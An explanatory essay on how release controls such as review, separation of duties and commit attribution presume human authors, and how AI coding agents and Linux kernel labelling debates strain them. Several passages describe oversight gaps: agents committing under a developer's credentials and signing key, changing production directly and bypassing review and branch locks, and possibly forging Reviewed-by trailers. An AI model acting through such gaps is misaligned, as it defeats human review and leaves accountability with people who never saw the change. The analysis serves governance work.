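# Release controls that assume a human author, and what happens to them when an AI agent makes the change

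## What do release controls assume about the author of a change?

Release controls are the rules and technical barriers by which a software organisation decides what reaches production, the systems that its customers and staff use. A change is any modification of code, configuration, infrastructure or data that affects a running system. Most organisations combine several controls. They record who made each change, have a second person review it, stop the people who write software from also releasing it, have a board review risky changes, and forbid changes at sensitive times such as the close of a financial year.

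Release controls were developed around human authors, but agents now make changes too. An agent here is a language model running in a loop with tools and credentials, so that it can write files, run commands and propose or carry out changes. Whether a control still works when an agent is the author depends on what it required of the author. The rules often leave that unstated, because for most of their history every author was a person.

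### From edit to production

Suppose a shop's order service waits five seconds for its database to answer and then gives up. At busy hours some queries take longer, and customers see an error. Ruth, a developer, decides to raise the limit, called a timeout, to thirty seconds. The change is only one line long, but a slow query can now hold its database connection for six times as long. If enough slow queries run at once, the service runs out of connections and fails for everybody.

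Ruth edits the file and makes a commit, a recorded set of modifications in version control. The glossary of Git, the most common version control system, defines a commit as a single point in a project's history. Each commit records an author, a committer, a date and links to the commits before it. Attribution, the practice of tying every change to the person or system that made it, happens at this point. SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry specification for software supply chain security, says that code-hosting platforms should attribute activity to authenticated identities. From the second of its four levels up, it also requires them to issue tamper-resistant evidence of who made each change, when, and under which controls.

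The commit sits on a branch, a separate line of development. To bring it into the shared branch the company releases from, Ruth opens a pull request. *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting service GitHub, describes a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Colleagues see the old and new lines of code side by side and comment on them, while automated checks run tests, builds and security scans. The new timeout would probably pass these checks, since few test suites reproduce a busy hour.

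Branch protection turns these habits into rules that the hosting service enforces on a chosen branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a repository's administrators can require that particular checks pass, that a certain number of people with write access approve the change, and that someone other than the last person to push approves the latest version. By default, these rules do not apply to administrators.

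Two-person review applies at the approval stage and requires two different trusted people to agree to a change before it enters the shared branch. SLSA requires this at its highest level and accepts either an uploader and a separate reviewer or two separate reviewers. Both people must agree to the final version, so when Ruth merges the change after her colleague Omar approves it, she cannot add another line.

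Deployment then puts the merged code onto the production systems. Many companies apply separation of duties at this step, which means dividing a sensitive process so that no single party can carry out all of it. *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of the P-SSCRM framework for managing supply-chain risk, gives the example of not letting contracted developers promote their own code to production. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that a team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers of a deployment, one of whom must approve it. The team can also bar whoever started the deployment from approving it.

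The same page describes how to hand the decision to an outside change management system such as ServiceNow. A company can use this to enforce the decisions of its change advisory board, a group that assesses and authorises proposed changes before release. A code freeze is a period when changes to a system are forbidden or need special approval, and a change window is a period when the organisation allows them. A team can announce a freeze in a message and rely on people to respect it. It can also lock the branch, which makes it read-only.

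### What the controls need from a human author

Reviewers catch errors largely by comparing what the author meant with what the author wrote. Google asks a second engineer to confirm that the code "does what the author claims it does". Omar can see from the edited line that Ruth replaced a five with a thirty, but not whether she measured the slow queries, picked a round number, or overlooked the limit on connections, so he asks her. Her answer is useful because she had an intention before she typed anything and understood the line when she changed it. Automated checks don't depend on her intention or understanding, but they only compare the code with what somebody earlier thought to test.

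Review can deter an author from making a bad change before anyone reads it. GitHub's *3 ways to meet compliance needs without slowing down agility*, a guide for regulated companies, cites SLSA's description of two-person review as a practice for "catching mistakes and deterring bad behavior". An author who hides a back door in a change risks dismissal, a ruined reputation and perhaps prosecution, and a careless author risks embarrassment in front of the reviewer. Deterrence therefore assumes that the author has something to lose and a stable identity, so that a penalty can reach the right person, possibly months later.

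Several controls aim to prevent one party from acting alone. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, which covers a security control from the United States standards institute, explains that separation of duties reduces the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". A dishonest developer then needs an accomplice, but only if the two accounts involved belong to two people who judge independently. If one developer can also operate a colleague's account, that developer can satisfy a two-person rule alone.

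SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human and puts automation in a separate category, the "trusted robot", whose identity and code no one may influence unilaterally. An organisation may permanently exempt such a robot from two-person review. SLSA's examples include Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to the outside software a project depends on. An AI agent fits neither category well, because it is not a human and one person can steer much of what it does by writing its task.

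Release controls also assume that the author can answer for the result. If the order service fails in November, someone has to explain the thirty seconds, repair the damage and, if the change was negligent, bear the consequences. The commit identifies Ruth, which helps because she is still the same person in November, remembers at least some of her reasoning, and has a manager. To be answerable, an author needs a stable identity, an understanding of the change, and something to lose, but a name in the author field supplies only the identity.

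Code review also spreads knowledge, which was the original reason for it at Google. *Code Review at Google* (Söderberg, 2020) traces the practice to when a research prototype was becoming production code that future engineers would have to read. Consistent style, proper tests and security oversight were benefits the company discovered later. Once Omar has reviewed the timeout, two people know why it is thirty, and both bring that knowledge to the next decision about the database. Spreading knowledge this way depends on an author who understood the change and will still be there to use or pass on what they learned.

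Limiting the pace of change is the least visible function. Some controls do this by rule, including freezes, change windows and GitHub's wait timer, which can hold a deployment for up to thirty days. Human authors also limit the pace, because they can only make so many changes. Ruth finishes perhaps a few on a good day, so a company can plan how many reviewers it needs and how long its board's agenda will be. GitHub's compliance guide warns that requiring too many reviewers may slow delivery. That advice makes sense if reviewers can roughly keep up with authors, but branch protection doesn't guarantee that they can.

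### Three ways in which an agent makes the change

Ruth could instead have an agent handle the timeout. She is then the requester, the person who gave the agent the task that led to the change. The edited line may be identical, but the change differs in whose name is on the record, which permissions were used, and whether anyone asked for it specifically.

An agent can make a change under the requester's account. Microsoft calls this delegated access in its guidance on access for agents, meaning that the agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user. Ruth tells a coding agent on her laptop to stop the order service from failing at busy hours. The agent searches the code, finds the five-second limit, changes it to thirty, commits the file and opens a pull request, all with Ruth's credentials. Unless the agent or Ruth adds a note, the commit looks like any other of hers. Omar reviews it believing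 that she chose the number. If he asks why she did not try ten seconds first, she may have to ask the agent or make up a reason. Her approval as author counts as one of the two that the rule requires, whether or not she read the line.

**Under an identity of its own.** GitHub's cloud agent, Copilot, works this way. As GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) sets out, Copilot appears as the author of each commit and the human who gave it the task appears as co-author, with a link to the log of the session. GitHub signs these commits, so that a reader can confirm where they came from. The service also restricts what the agent can do:

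- It can push only to a single branch, which is either a new one or the branch of the pull request on which someone called it in.
- It cannot mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it.
- Automated workflows on its pull request wait, by default, until a person with write access allows them to run.

Ruth assigns the timeout problem to Copilot, which opens a draft pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns requesters that their own approval will not count toward the repository's required number, so Omar has to approve. He now knows that Ruth did not write the line, but it is less clear whom he should ask about the ten seconds. He can read the session log, ask Ruth what she wanted, or mention the agent in a comment and get a reply or a new commit. The name Copilot consistently identifies a product, but nobody can discipline a product or ask it to make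 amends in November.

**An agent can start work on a trigger, with no one requesting the change.** GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced automations that run hourly, daily or weekly, or whenever someone opens an issue or opens or updates a pull request. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes a similar feature of Claude Code, its coding agent. One of its examples is close to the timeout case. A monitoring tool starts the routine when errors cross a threshold and passes it the alert text. The agent runs without approval prompts, compares the error with recent commits, and opens a draft pull request with a proposed fix for the on-call engineer to review.

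Suppose Ruth set up such a routine in spring. At ten past three one night in October, the database slows down, an alert fires, and the agent proposes a change to thirty seconds. Ruth asked only for a response to alerts in general, months earlier, and she may since have moved to another team. Both companies still put her name on the work. Anthropic's routines belong to an individual account, and their commits and pull requests appear under that person's GitHub user. According to *About Copilot automations*, GitHub attributes pull requests and code to whoever created the automation and bars that person from approving them. That rule keeps the review count intact. But the change still carries Ruth's name, although she neither wrote nor requested it and doesn't know about it when the agent proposes it.

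The standing task is itself a weak point. GitHub stores automations outside the repository, so they have no version history alongside the code and nobody reviews them in a pull request. Anyone with write access can create one, and nobody else, including repository administrators, can see it. Others can see the sessions it starts, including the prompt, but only after the agent has run. One person can therefore write, without review, a prompt that shapes many later changes, even if each of those changes needs a second person's approval.

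### Proposing a change and acting on production

In all three cases so far, the agent opens a pull request, and the change must still pass checks, be approved and be deployed before it reaches customers. An agent with credentials for the production environment can bypass those steps. One example is Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, named for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping running systems healthy. Microsoft says the agent can take any action available through the command line of Azure, its cloud platform, including restarting an application, changing its configuration and assigning access rights. If the timeout is a setting of the running application, the agent can raise it with one command. It makes no commit and opens no pull request, so branch protection and code review don't apply.

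A missing permission can still stop the agent, because a system outside the agent grants or refuses permissions regardless of what the agent tries to do. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that each agent has its own identity and that the customer chooses its permission level. With "Reader" the agent can mostly just view resources, and with "Privileged" it can change them. If the agent lacks a permission, it can ask an administrator to let it use their permissions for a single operation, after which it returns to its own identity.

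The other barrier is human approval, which depends on a setting. According to Microsoft, in Review mode the agent proposes an infrastructure command and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it executes the command and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but its documentation lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks. The agent-wide default of Review applies only when a plan or task has no setting of its own. Microsoft also advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch triggers to Autonomous if they consistently approve the resulting proposals.

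In another version of the ten past three incident, the alert starts an incident response plan that somebody left on its default, and the agent has a Privileged identity. The agent raises the timeout on the live service, the errors stop, and Ruth finds a report in the morning. The file in the repository may still set the timeout to five, in which case the next deployment could restore the old limit unnoticed. If the team had locked the branch that night for a freeze, the agent could still have made the same change, because the lock applies to commits and the agent made none.

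## What does a commit record when an agent wrote the change?

When an agent writes a change, the commit is the main lasting record of who wrote it. Git accepts most of that record without checking it.

### Names, signatures and trailers

Git stores two identities with each commit. The author is whoever wrote the change, and the committer is whoever added it to the repository's history. Git records a name, an email address and a time for each. In a small company the two are usually the same person. They often differ in the Linux kernel project, where contributors email their changes as patches to the maintainer of that part of the code, who commits the accepted ones.

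Git copies the names and email addresses in a commit from settings the user types in, and it accepts any text. In *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, a 2026 thread on the Python project's forum, one developer wrote that "Git is not an identity system" and that anyone could commit as Guido van Rossum, Python's creator. GitHub would then attribute the commit to whichever account matches the text. Users can set the commit's dates just as easily.

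Every commit also has an identifier, which Git computes from the commit's contents, including the names, the message and the identifier of the commit before it. If somebody later changes a name, that commit's identifier changes, and so do the identifiers of all the commits that follow. Anyone with an older copy can therefore detect the edit, but the identifier doesn't show whether the name was correct in the first place.

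A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence. Anyone with the signer's public key can check that the matching private key was used to sign exactly this commit, but the signature doesn't show who wrote the code. If Ruth's coding agent runs on her laptop and can reach her unlocked signing key, its commits will carry her valid signature. GitHub's signature on a Copilot commit is better evidence that an agent was involved, because GitHub runs the agent and keeps the key itself. A hosting service also records which account uploaded a commit, but that record stays in the service's logs and isn't included in copies of the repository.

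Trailers are lines at the end of a commit message that pair a label, such as Reviewed-by, Co-authored-by or Assisted-by, with a value. Git has commands for adding and extracting them, but the values are ordinary text. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, a guide for software teams, shows how to add an Assisted-by line automatically with a hook, a script that Git runs just before it opens the message for editing. The script adds the line only if a particular variable on the machine names an agent. If nobody has set that variable, the commit looks like unaided human work. Even when the script adds the line, a developer can delete it in the editor.

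### Why Signed-off-by is a legal statement

One trailer, Signed-off-by, has a legal meaning. It is only a typed line, not a cryptographic signature, despite its name. In Git, the option `-s` adds the line and `-S` creates a cryptographic signature.

A contributor who adds the line agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text that the Linux project adopted in 2004 and many other projects now use. The contributor certifies one of the following:

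- They created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- It builds on earlier work whose licence, as far as they know, allows them to submit it.
- Somebody who certified the same gave it to them, and they have not modified it.

Contributors also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely. If a company later claims that it owns the code, the project can point to a person who vouched that they had the right to submit it. A program cannot vouch for anything in this sense, because it holds no rights and nobody can sue it.

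The certificate covers where code came from and under what licence. It doesn't require the signer to have tested or understood the change. Even the rights may be uncertain when a human signs for a model's output. A participant in the Python thread pointed out that the law had yet to settle whether a contributor can grant the necessary rights in generated code.

### How the Linux kernel tried to label agents

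Jonathan Corbet (2025), who maintains the kernel's documentation and reports on the project for the news site LWN, traced the labelling debate to a June 2025 talk by Sasha Levin, a kernel developer who had used a large language model (LLM) to generate a patch. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews, an LLM had written all of a patch that Levin submitted to version 6.15, including the explanation in the commit message, and he had not disclosed this. Other developers reviewed and tested the patch, but it still reduced the kernel's performance. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, conceded that it had not been properly reviewed, partly because it carried no label. Reviewers also miss faults in code that people write, so they might have missed this one even if the patch had been labelled.

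On 27 July 2025, Levin (2025) proposed in *agents: add legal requirements and agent attribution guidelines* that coding agents must identify themselves by name, model and version in a Co-developed-by trailer, and must not add their own Signed-off-by line. Levin applied the rule to the proposal itself, which lists Claude as co-developer and carries his own sign-off. The ban on agent sign-offs conflicted with an existing kernel rule that each Co-developed-by trailer must be followed directly by that co-developer's own Signed-off-by.

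The kernel's leading developers discussed the question at their annual Maintainers Summit later that year. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that they agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Torvalds doubted that disclosure needed its own trailer and thought a sentence in the commit message would be enough. In December, Levin posted *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, the patch that created the policy document. By then his proposals used a new trailer, Assisted-by.

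Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, which shipped with Linux 7.0 in 2026, states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all the generated code, check its licensing, add a personal sign-off and take full responsibility. These duties go well beyond the certificate's own text, and whether one person can fulfil them is a separate question. The commit names the agent in a line of the form `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`, followed by any specialised analysis tools, but not compilers or text editors.

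Levin had promised to write the policy down but had not committed to enforcing it, and the tooling could do little to enforce it either. *checkpatch: add support for Assisted-by tag* (Levin, 2026) updated the kernel's script for catching common mistakes in patches to recognise the new line. The script looks for text, a colon and more text, so a made-up agent and version would pass, as would a patch without the line. At the end of March 2026, Corbet (2026) noticed that the project's main guide to submitting patches did not mention the requirement, and proposed a short addition in *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*.

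Contributors who knew the rule could still be unsure when it applied. In a March exchange titled *How should we handle using AI for reviewing commits?*, to which Levin (2026) replied, Theodore Ts'o described a patch with no LLM-generated code. He had written it after an AI review tool flagged concerns about an earlier commit, and quoted those concerns in the message.

### The dispute of July 2026

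In July, Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, questioned the value of so much detail. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026) complained that the kernel's history had become free advertising for AI companies. He argued that most contributors outside the core group would not disclose their use of AI anyway, and he would have preferred to abolish the requirement. As a compromise, he suggested a uniform `Assisted-by: LLM` tag, which would still prompt careful review.

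A day later Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement for LLM attribution. He wrote that contributors followed it unevenly, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had explained why the project collected the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, replied that he wanted the attribution so he could review such patches accordingly. If he suspected that someone had left it out, he could ask, and if they lied, "that's on them". Koolstra (2026) quotes both in a reply to Layton's *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*.

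The two sides wanted the label for different purposes. Kroah-Hartman needed a yes or no during review, and he told Layton he didn't care whether contributors made up the name. A model's name and version matter mainly afterwards, for instance when someone finds that a model tends to make a certain mistake and wants to search for its other work. Brown (2026) replied to Brauner that the project had wanted the names to inform its assessment of patches, but he suspected that the differences between patches came from the operator's skill. According to another message in the July discussion, developers can run the same model in different agent programs, so a model's name alone does not identify the tool.

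Several people would have preferred a record of how much of the work the LLM did. Brauner replied to one message with mock examples ranging from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue". When Corbet (2026) circulated Brauner's short form for approval on 22 July, Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that he had already instructed his agent to add notes such as `[design, codegen, tests]`. These notes are more useful to a reviewer than a product name, but they depend on the agent following its instruction file and describing its own work correctly.

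Corbet also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by lines from patches before applying them. A contributor could therefore disclose the tool and the commit could still be unlabelled. By August, a development copy of the Linux kernel documentation contained the shorter form `Assisted-by: LLM`. It still barred agents from adding sign-offs, and it also barred AI assistants from sending bug reports themselves.

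### What applies to the kernel now

At the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026, about thirty developers agreed to abandon the trailer. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports LWN's count for the 7.3 development cycle up to its seventh release candidate. In that period, 1,884 of 18,533 non-merge changesets, or about 10 percent, carried the trailer. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors now use LLMs.

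Those two numbers don't show how often contributors conceal their use of AI, because Airlie's is a guess and counts people rather than changes. A contributor may use an LLM for one patch in five, or only to polish the English in a message. A maintainer may also have removed the label from some of the untagged changesets. LWN thinks the true share of AI-assisted work is far above 10 percent, and nobody at the summit seems to have thought otherwise. A missing label in the kernel's history is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the code unaided.

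Some contributors had never read the labelling rule, and others did not disclose their AI use because they feared a backlash. Corbet told the meeting to enforce the requirement or drop it. Torvalds worried that a compulsory label would scare people away from the tools. He had argued in January that documentation could not stop people from sending bad AI-generated patches, because those people do not label them. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a Not-assisted-by line. Arnd Bergmann thought it would help him decide which contributors to spend time on.

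Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected to removing the line without a replacement. He argued that a policy sets out what the project expects, which is useful even if some people cheat. The kernel project has always had contributors who ignore its rules, and it has always rejected their work. This is a reasonable defence of the rule as an expectation, but a weaker one of the trailer as a record, because someone reading it a year later has to rely on the contributors who didn't comply as well as those who did.

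Levin posted the patch to remove the requirement the next day. By mid-October several prominent maintainers supported it, including Kroah-Hartman, but according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* the project had not yet merged it. The ban on agents signing off stays, as do the human's responsibility under the DCO and a separate document on generated content. A July message about the removal pointed out that this document asks contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) described the decision as fully dropping the requirement to mark commits, which is accurate for the label, but maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch.

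The summit suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Torvalds did something similar that month when he wrote, in the description of an experimental series, that an LLM coding assistant had produced the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the text under his direction. A reviewer learns far more from that than from a three-letter label. But the cover letter does not become part of the individual commits. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that nobody will be able to tell easily whether LLM-generated code introduced a defect. An investigator could still search the mailing list's public archive, provided that the contributor disclosed anything there.

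LPAR also warns of a risk to the kernel's licence. The US Copyright Office lets applicants claim only the human-authored parts of a mixed work, and the post concludes that a project that cannot identify those parts could not enforce its licence in the United States. This conclusion goes further than the guidance the post quotes, which is about how applicants describe their work. LPAR acknowledges that case law has not settled the question.

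Agents are doing more of the work. In *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026), Tom's Hardware reports that Torvalds attributed much of the second release candidate of Linux 7.4 to "various AI fixes". Batt, in *As distros debate using AI code*, wrote that Linux 7.5 might add guides for AI agents, so the kernel's documentation may change again.

### Crediting the agent as co-author

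Many coding tools record the agent as an author or co-author of the commit. GitHub puts Copilot in the author field, while other tools keep the human there and add a Co-authored-by line for the agent.

Either way, the credit can interfere with other controls. Python requires contributors to sign a licence agreement, and an automated checker looks up each commit's author to see whether that person has signed. The Python thread began when a contributor's pull request got stuck because the checker found Copilot listed as the author. The contributor then rewrote the commits under their own name, which a Python developer called the right solution for the time being. The contributor had to remove the agent from the author field to pass a check on legal responsibility, even though that field had been the most accurate statement in the record of what wrote the code.

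Another participant argued that this is how it should be, because the author is the person whom others can hold responsible. Git stores an email address so that people can contact the author, the participant wrote, and contacting Copilot is pointless. Critics of Copilot's co-author line likewise object that authorship carries duties an agent cannot fulfil. The contributor who started the thread had a reasonable concern, though, that deleting the agent's name did not seem transparent. A separate line such as Assisted-by, if someone adds it, meets both concerns because it discloses the tool and leaves the human as the accountable author.

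Automatic credit can also be false. Attested Delivery reports that version 1.117 of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, turned on AI co-author lines by default. A bug then credited Copilot with completions that had not come from it, even for users who had turned AI features off. Microsoft reversed the default in the next version and fixed the bug in the one after. Commits from that period can therefore name an agent that had no part in them. Credit can also be missing, because a developer who pastes in an agent's code and commits it by hand leaves no trace of the agent.

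### Reading a commit a year later

Suppose that Ruth's agent wrote the timeout change on her laptop, and that her company uses the original, detailed form of the kernel's trailer. The commit might look like this:

```
commit 7d3e91b4
Author:     Ruth <ruth@shop.example>
AuthorDate: Tue Oct 6 10:42:17 2026 +0100
Commit:     Ruth <ruth@shop.example>
CommitDate: Tue Oct 6 15:08:51 2026 +0100

    Raise the order database timeout to 30 seconds

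    Some queries take longer than five seconds at busy
    hours, and customers see an error. Let them finish.

    Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-4.2
    Reviewed-by: Omar <omar@shop.example>
    Signed-off-by: Ruth <ruth@shop.example>
```

In October 2027 the order service runs out of database connections, and an investigator finds this commit. It shows which line changed and the previous code, and it gives a reason for the change, two people to talk to and the name of a model. If that model is known to write code that ignores connection limits, the investigator can search the history for other commits that name it. With the short form `Assisted-by: LLM`, the search would return commits from every model.

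The investigator cannot tell whether the agent wrote the number thirty, the explanation or both. The message doesn't include the task Ruth gave the agent, the files it read or the alternatives it considered. Ruth's sign-off doesn't prove she looked at the line. Her agent could have typed all three trailers, including Omar's, so the investigator would have to compare the Reviewed-by line with the hosting service's record of approvals. The later commit date suggests that somebody amended the commit during the afternoon, but it doesn't show what they changed.

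The investigator also cannot settle these questions by repeating the work. TODO Group, a network for companies' open-source offices, points out that the same prompt may produce different output each time. The provider may also have withdrawn the model. With a link to the session log, like the one in Copilot's commits, the investigator could answer many of the questions, if the service still has the log.

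### What a provenance attestation can add

A provenance attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement of how a piece of software was made and which checks it passed. Software usually comes with one that describes the build, the automated process that turns source code into something a computer can run. TODO Group suggests that when an agent took part, the attestation should record the model, the instructions that guided it, the level of human review and who was responsible.

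Attested Delivery shows one way to do this with existing tools. During the build, a script copies the Assisted-by lines from the new commits into an extra field of the SLSA provenance. The build job then signs the provenance with an identity specific to that run. Anyone can later check which workflow produced the software, from which commit, and what the field contained when the job signed it, and nobody can forge this record by editing a commit message.

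The signature does not make the copied lines true. If Ruth left out the trailer, the script records an empty list, and the attestation is still validly signed. Someone could easily mistake the signed empty list for confirmation that no AI was involved. The job assembles the field itself, so anyone who can edit the workflow can change what the job copies.

A system that runs the agent can keep a better record, because it can log events as they happen. TODO Group describes OpenFab, an experimental open-source project that takes a request in plain language, writes a specification with criteria a machine can check, produces the code and runs the checks. If the checks pass, it signs an attestation. It keeps the agent's operating instructions in a versioned file, so an investigator could recover the instructions that applied when a change was made. It can also require approval from a set number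 of people and record who gave it.

In a system like this, the model's name can come from the service that called the model, and an approval can come from an authenticated account. The record of human review still shows only that someone approved. Omar may have spent an hour or three seconds on the change, and he may have asked another agent to read it for him. The attestation also covers only the work that passed through the system. If Ruth generated the code in another program and pasted it in, the company would have only her word for where it came from.

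## Can a named person answer for a change they did not write?

A provenance record can show that Ruth requested a change and Omar approved it, but not whether either of them can answer for it. The Linux kernel's policy gives the human submitter full responsibility for an agent's code, and a company could adopt the same rule for its staff in one sentence. Ruth's obligations under that rule would be less clear, because people use "accountable" to mean several things. A rule can require her to repair the damage, but it can't give her knowledge she lacked when the change went in.

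### Four meanings of "accountable"

Suppose that Ruth committed her agent's change to the timeout, and the order service failed in November.

Ruth's manager may first want her to explain the change. If she studied the code, she can say why thirty seconds looked acceptable, just as she could for a line a former colleague wrote. To explain why the agent chose thirty, she has to rely on the session log or the agent's own account.

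Accountability can also mean that the person could have prevented the harm. Ruth could have given the agent a narrower task, written the line herself, or read it and noticed the limit on connections. She had a real chance to catch the problem because the change was only one line. If the agent had edited forty files and she'd had ten minutes to review them, she would still have had the authority to reject the work, but little chance of finding the line that caused the harm.

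Liability concerns who bears the consequences, such as dismissal, damages or a ban from a project. A contract or a rule can make someone liable for harm they had no practical way to prevent. So a company can have someone liable for every change its agents make without knowing whether that person could have stopped a bad one.

The duty to repair concerns future work. Whoever takes it on needs skill, access and time, but doesn't need to have written the code. On-call engineers routinely repair other people's work, and when Ruth leaves the company, her successor can take over the duty.

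A requester who reads and understands a small change can be accountable in all four senses, except for the history of the agent's choices. A sponsor's position is weaker. A sponsor is the person an organisation names as responsible for an agent, including one that works without a specific request. Ruth is in that position when the routine she set up in spring responds to an alert at night. She can't explain a change she hasn't seen, and her only chance to prevent it was to configure the routine differently months earlier. But she may be liable for it, and she can help with the repair if she still works on that system.

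### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers were discussing this problem long before coding agents existed. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn while they operate cause some harms for which nobody can justly take the blame. He reasoned that people are responsible for an action only if they control it, meaning that they know the relevant facts, can freely decide to act, and can choose among suitable alternatives.

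The operating manual for an ordinary machine gives the operator that control. It describes how the machine will behave, so the operator can predict the results. By switching the machine on, she signals that she accepts responsibility for them. Matthias applies this even to candles, whose manual is common knowledge. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down their house, they are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

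Learning machines have no such manual. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so this one isn't simply a defect. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

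This argument applies even to a coding agent that does not learn on the job. The agent's output depends on the wording of the task, the files it reads and the results of its commands. It may also differ between two runs of the same task, so Ruth has no manual that would let her predict the number thirty.

She does have an advantage over the elevator's manufacturer, because the agent's code can wait in a pull request until somebody reads it, whereas the elevator's decision took effect at once. In a footnote, Matthias considered a similar remedy, having a human expert verify each result and take responsibility for it. He rejected it because his example, a system for diagnosing lung cancer, was meant for places without an expert. He added that if every machine could have a controlling expert, nobody would need the machine.

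Software companies do employ experts, and a developer can often read a change faster than she could write it. Human verification is therefore more practical for code than it was for his diagnostic system. But the second part of his objection still partly applies. The more carefully Ruth checks the agent's work, the less time the agent saves her, so she has a reason to check less. And when an agent changes production directly, no one can check the change before it takes effect.

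In practice, people tend to blame somebody, even where Matthias worried that nobody could justly be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes human operators who take the blame for failures of automated systems that they only partly controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

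One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing through the system. They had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading they used instead was misleading. The plant's management had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Newspaper headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the control room and those who postponed maintenance.

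Some failures of automation end differently. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were against its manufacturer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

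Software outages often fit that description. Customers notice within minutes, managers want a cause the same day, and `git blame` immediately shows who last changed a line. If Ruth's name is on the commit, she is the obvious person to ask, while the choice of agent, its permissions and the pressure to merge quickly take longer to investigate. Elish was writing about public perceptions of fault, not legal liability, but people conducting an internal review can make the same mistake.

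A company that names a person for every change in order to close Matthias's gap may therefore create Elish's crumple zone.

### Does it help to assign responsibility in advance?

Defenders of such a rule can reply that Ruth chose to use the agent. If she knows she will answer for everything it commits in her name, she has a reason to limit what she delegates. She can keep tasks small enough that she can read the resulting changes, withhold production credentials, and write the payments code herself. The rule can therefore reduce the risk of harm, and blaming her if harm occurs is less unfair because she knew the terms. Matthias's account of ordinary machines supports part of this reply, since he holds that an operator accepts responsibility by putting the machine into operation.

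Aviation shows the limits of the argument. For decades a United States regulation has made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. Elish cites this rule, despite its clarity, as a case where responsibility did not match control. Pilots don't design the autopilot, and on a modern airliner it flies most of the route. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, news reports focused on how the pilots reacted when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus had already recognised the problem with those sensors and begun replacing them, but not yet on that aircraft.

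Knowing the rule in advance changes behaviour only if the person can act on it. If Ruth's manager requires her to use agents and judges her by the number of changes she merges, making her responsible will do little to limit what she delegates. Her manager should then share the responsibility, because he or she can lower the target. Sponsors also need to be able to act on the rule. When Ruth sets up her routine, she has good reason to make it ask for approval, but after she moves to another team she may no longer be able to change it. The company would have to transfer her responsibility together with the ability to switch the routine off.

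### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Some open-source projects now assign responsibility in advance through a written AI policy. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for such policies in 1,000 of the most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found them in 118. They searched contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM", removed false matches by hand, and added dedicated policy files. Of these policies, 78 percent allow AI-assisted contributions, 51 percent require contributors to disclose them, and 74 percent require a human in the loop.

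The 74 percent amounts to 88 of the 1,000 repositories. The search may have missed rules that projects keep elsewhere, but most of the popular projects apparently had no written expectation of this kind.

The policies demand different kinds of accountability. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, want contributors who can explain without AI tools what their changes do. The policy for Streamlit, a toolkit for building data applications, makes contributors responsible for correctness, testing and maintainability, which comes closer to a duty of repair. The uv project, which develops a tool for managing Python software, holds contributors responsible for the code they publish and itself responsible for "any code we merge and release". This is more realistic than holding only the contributor responsible, because the maintainers make the final decision and will still have the code if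 the contributor disappears.

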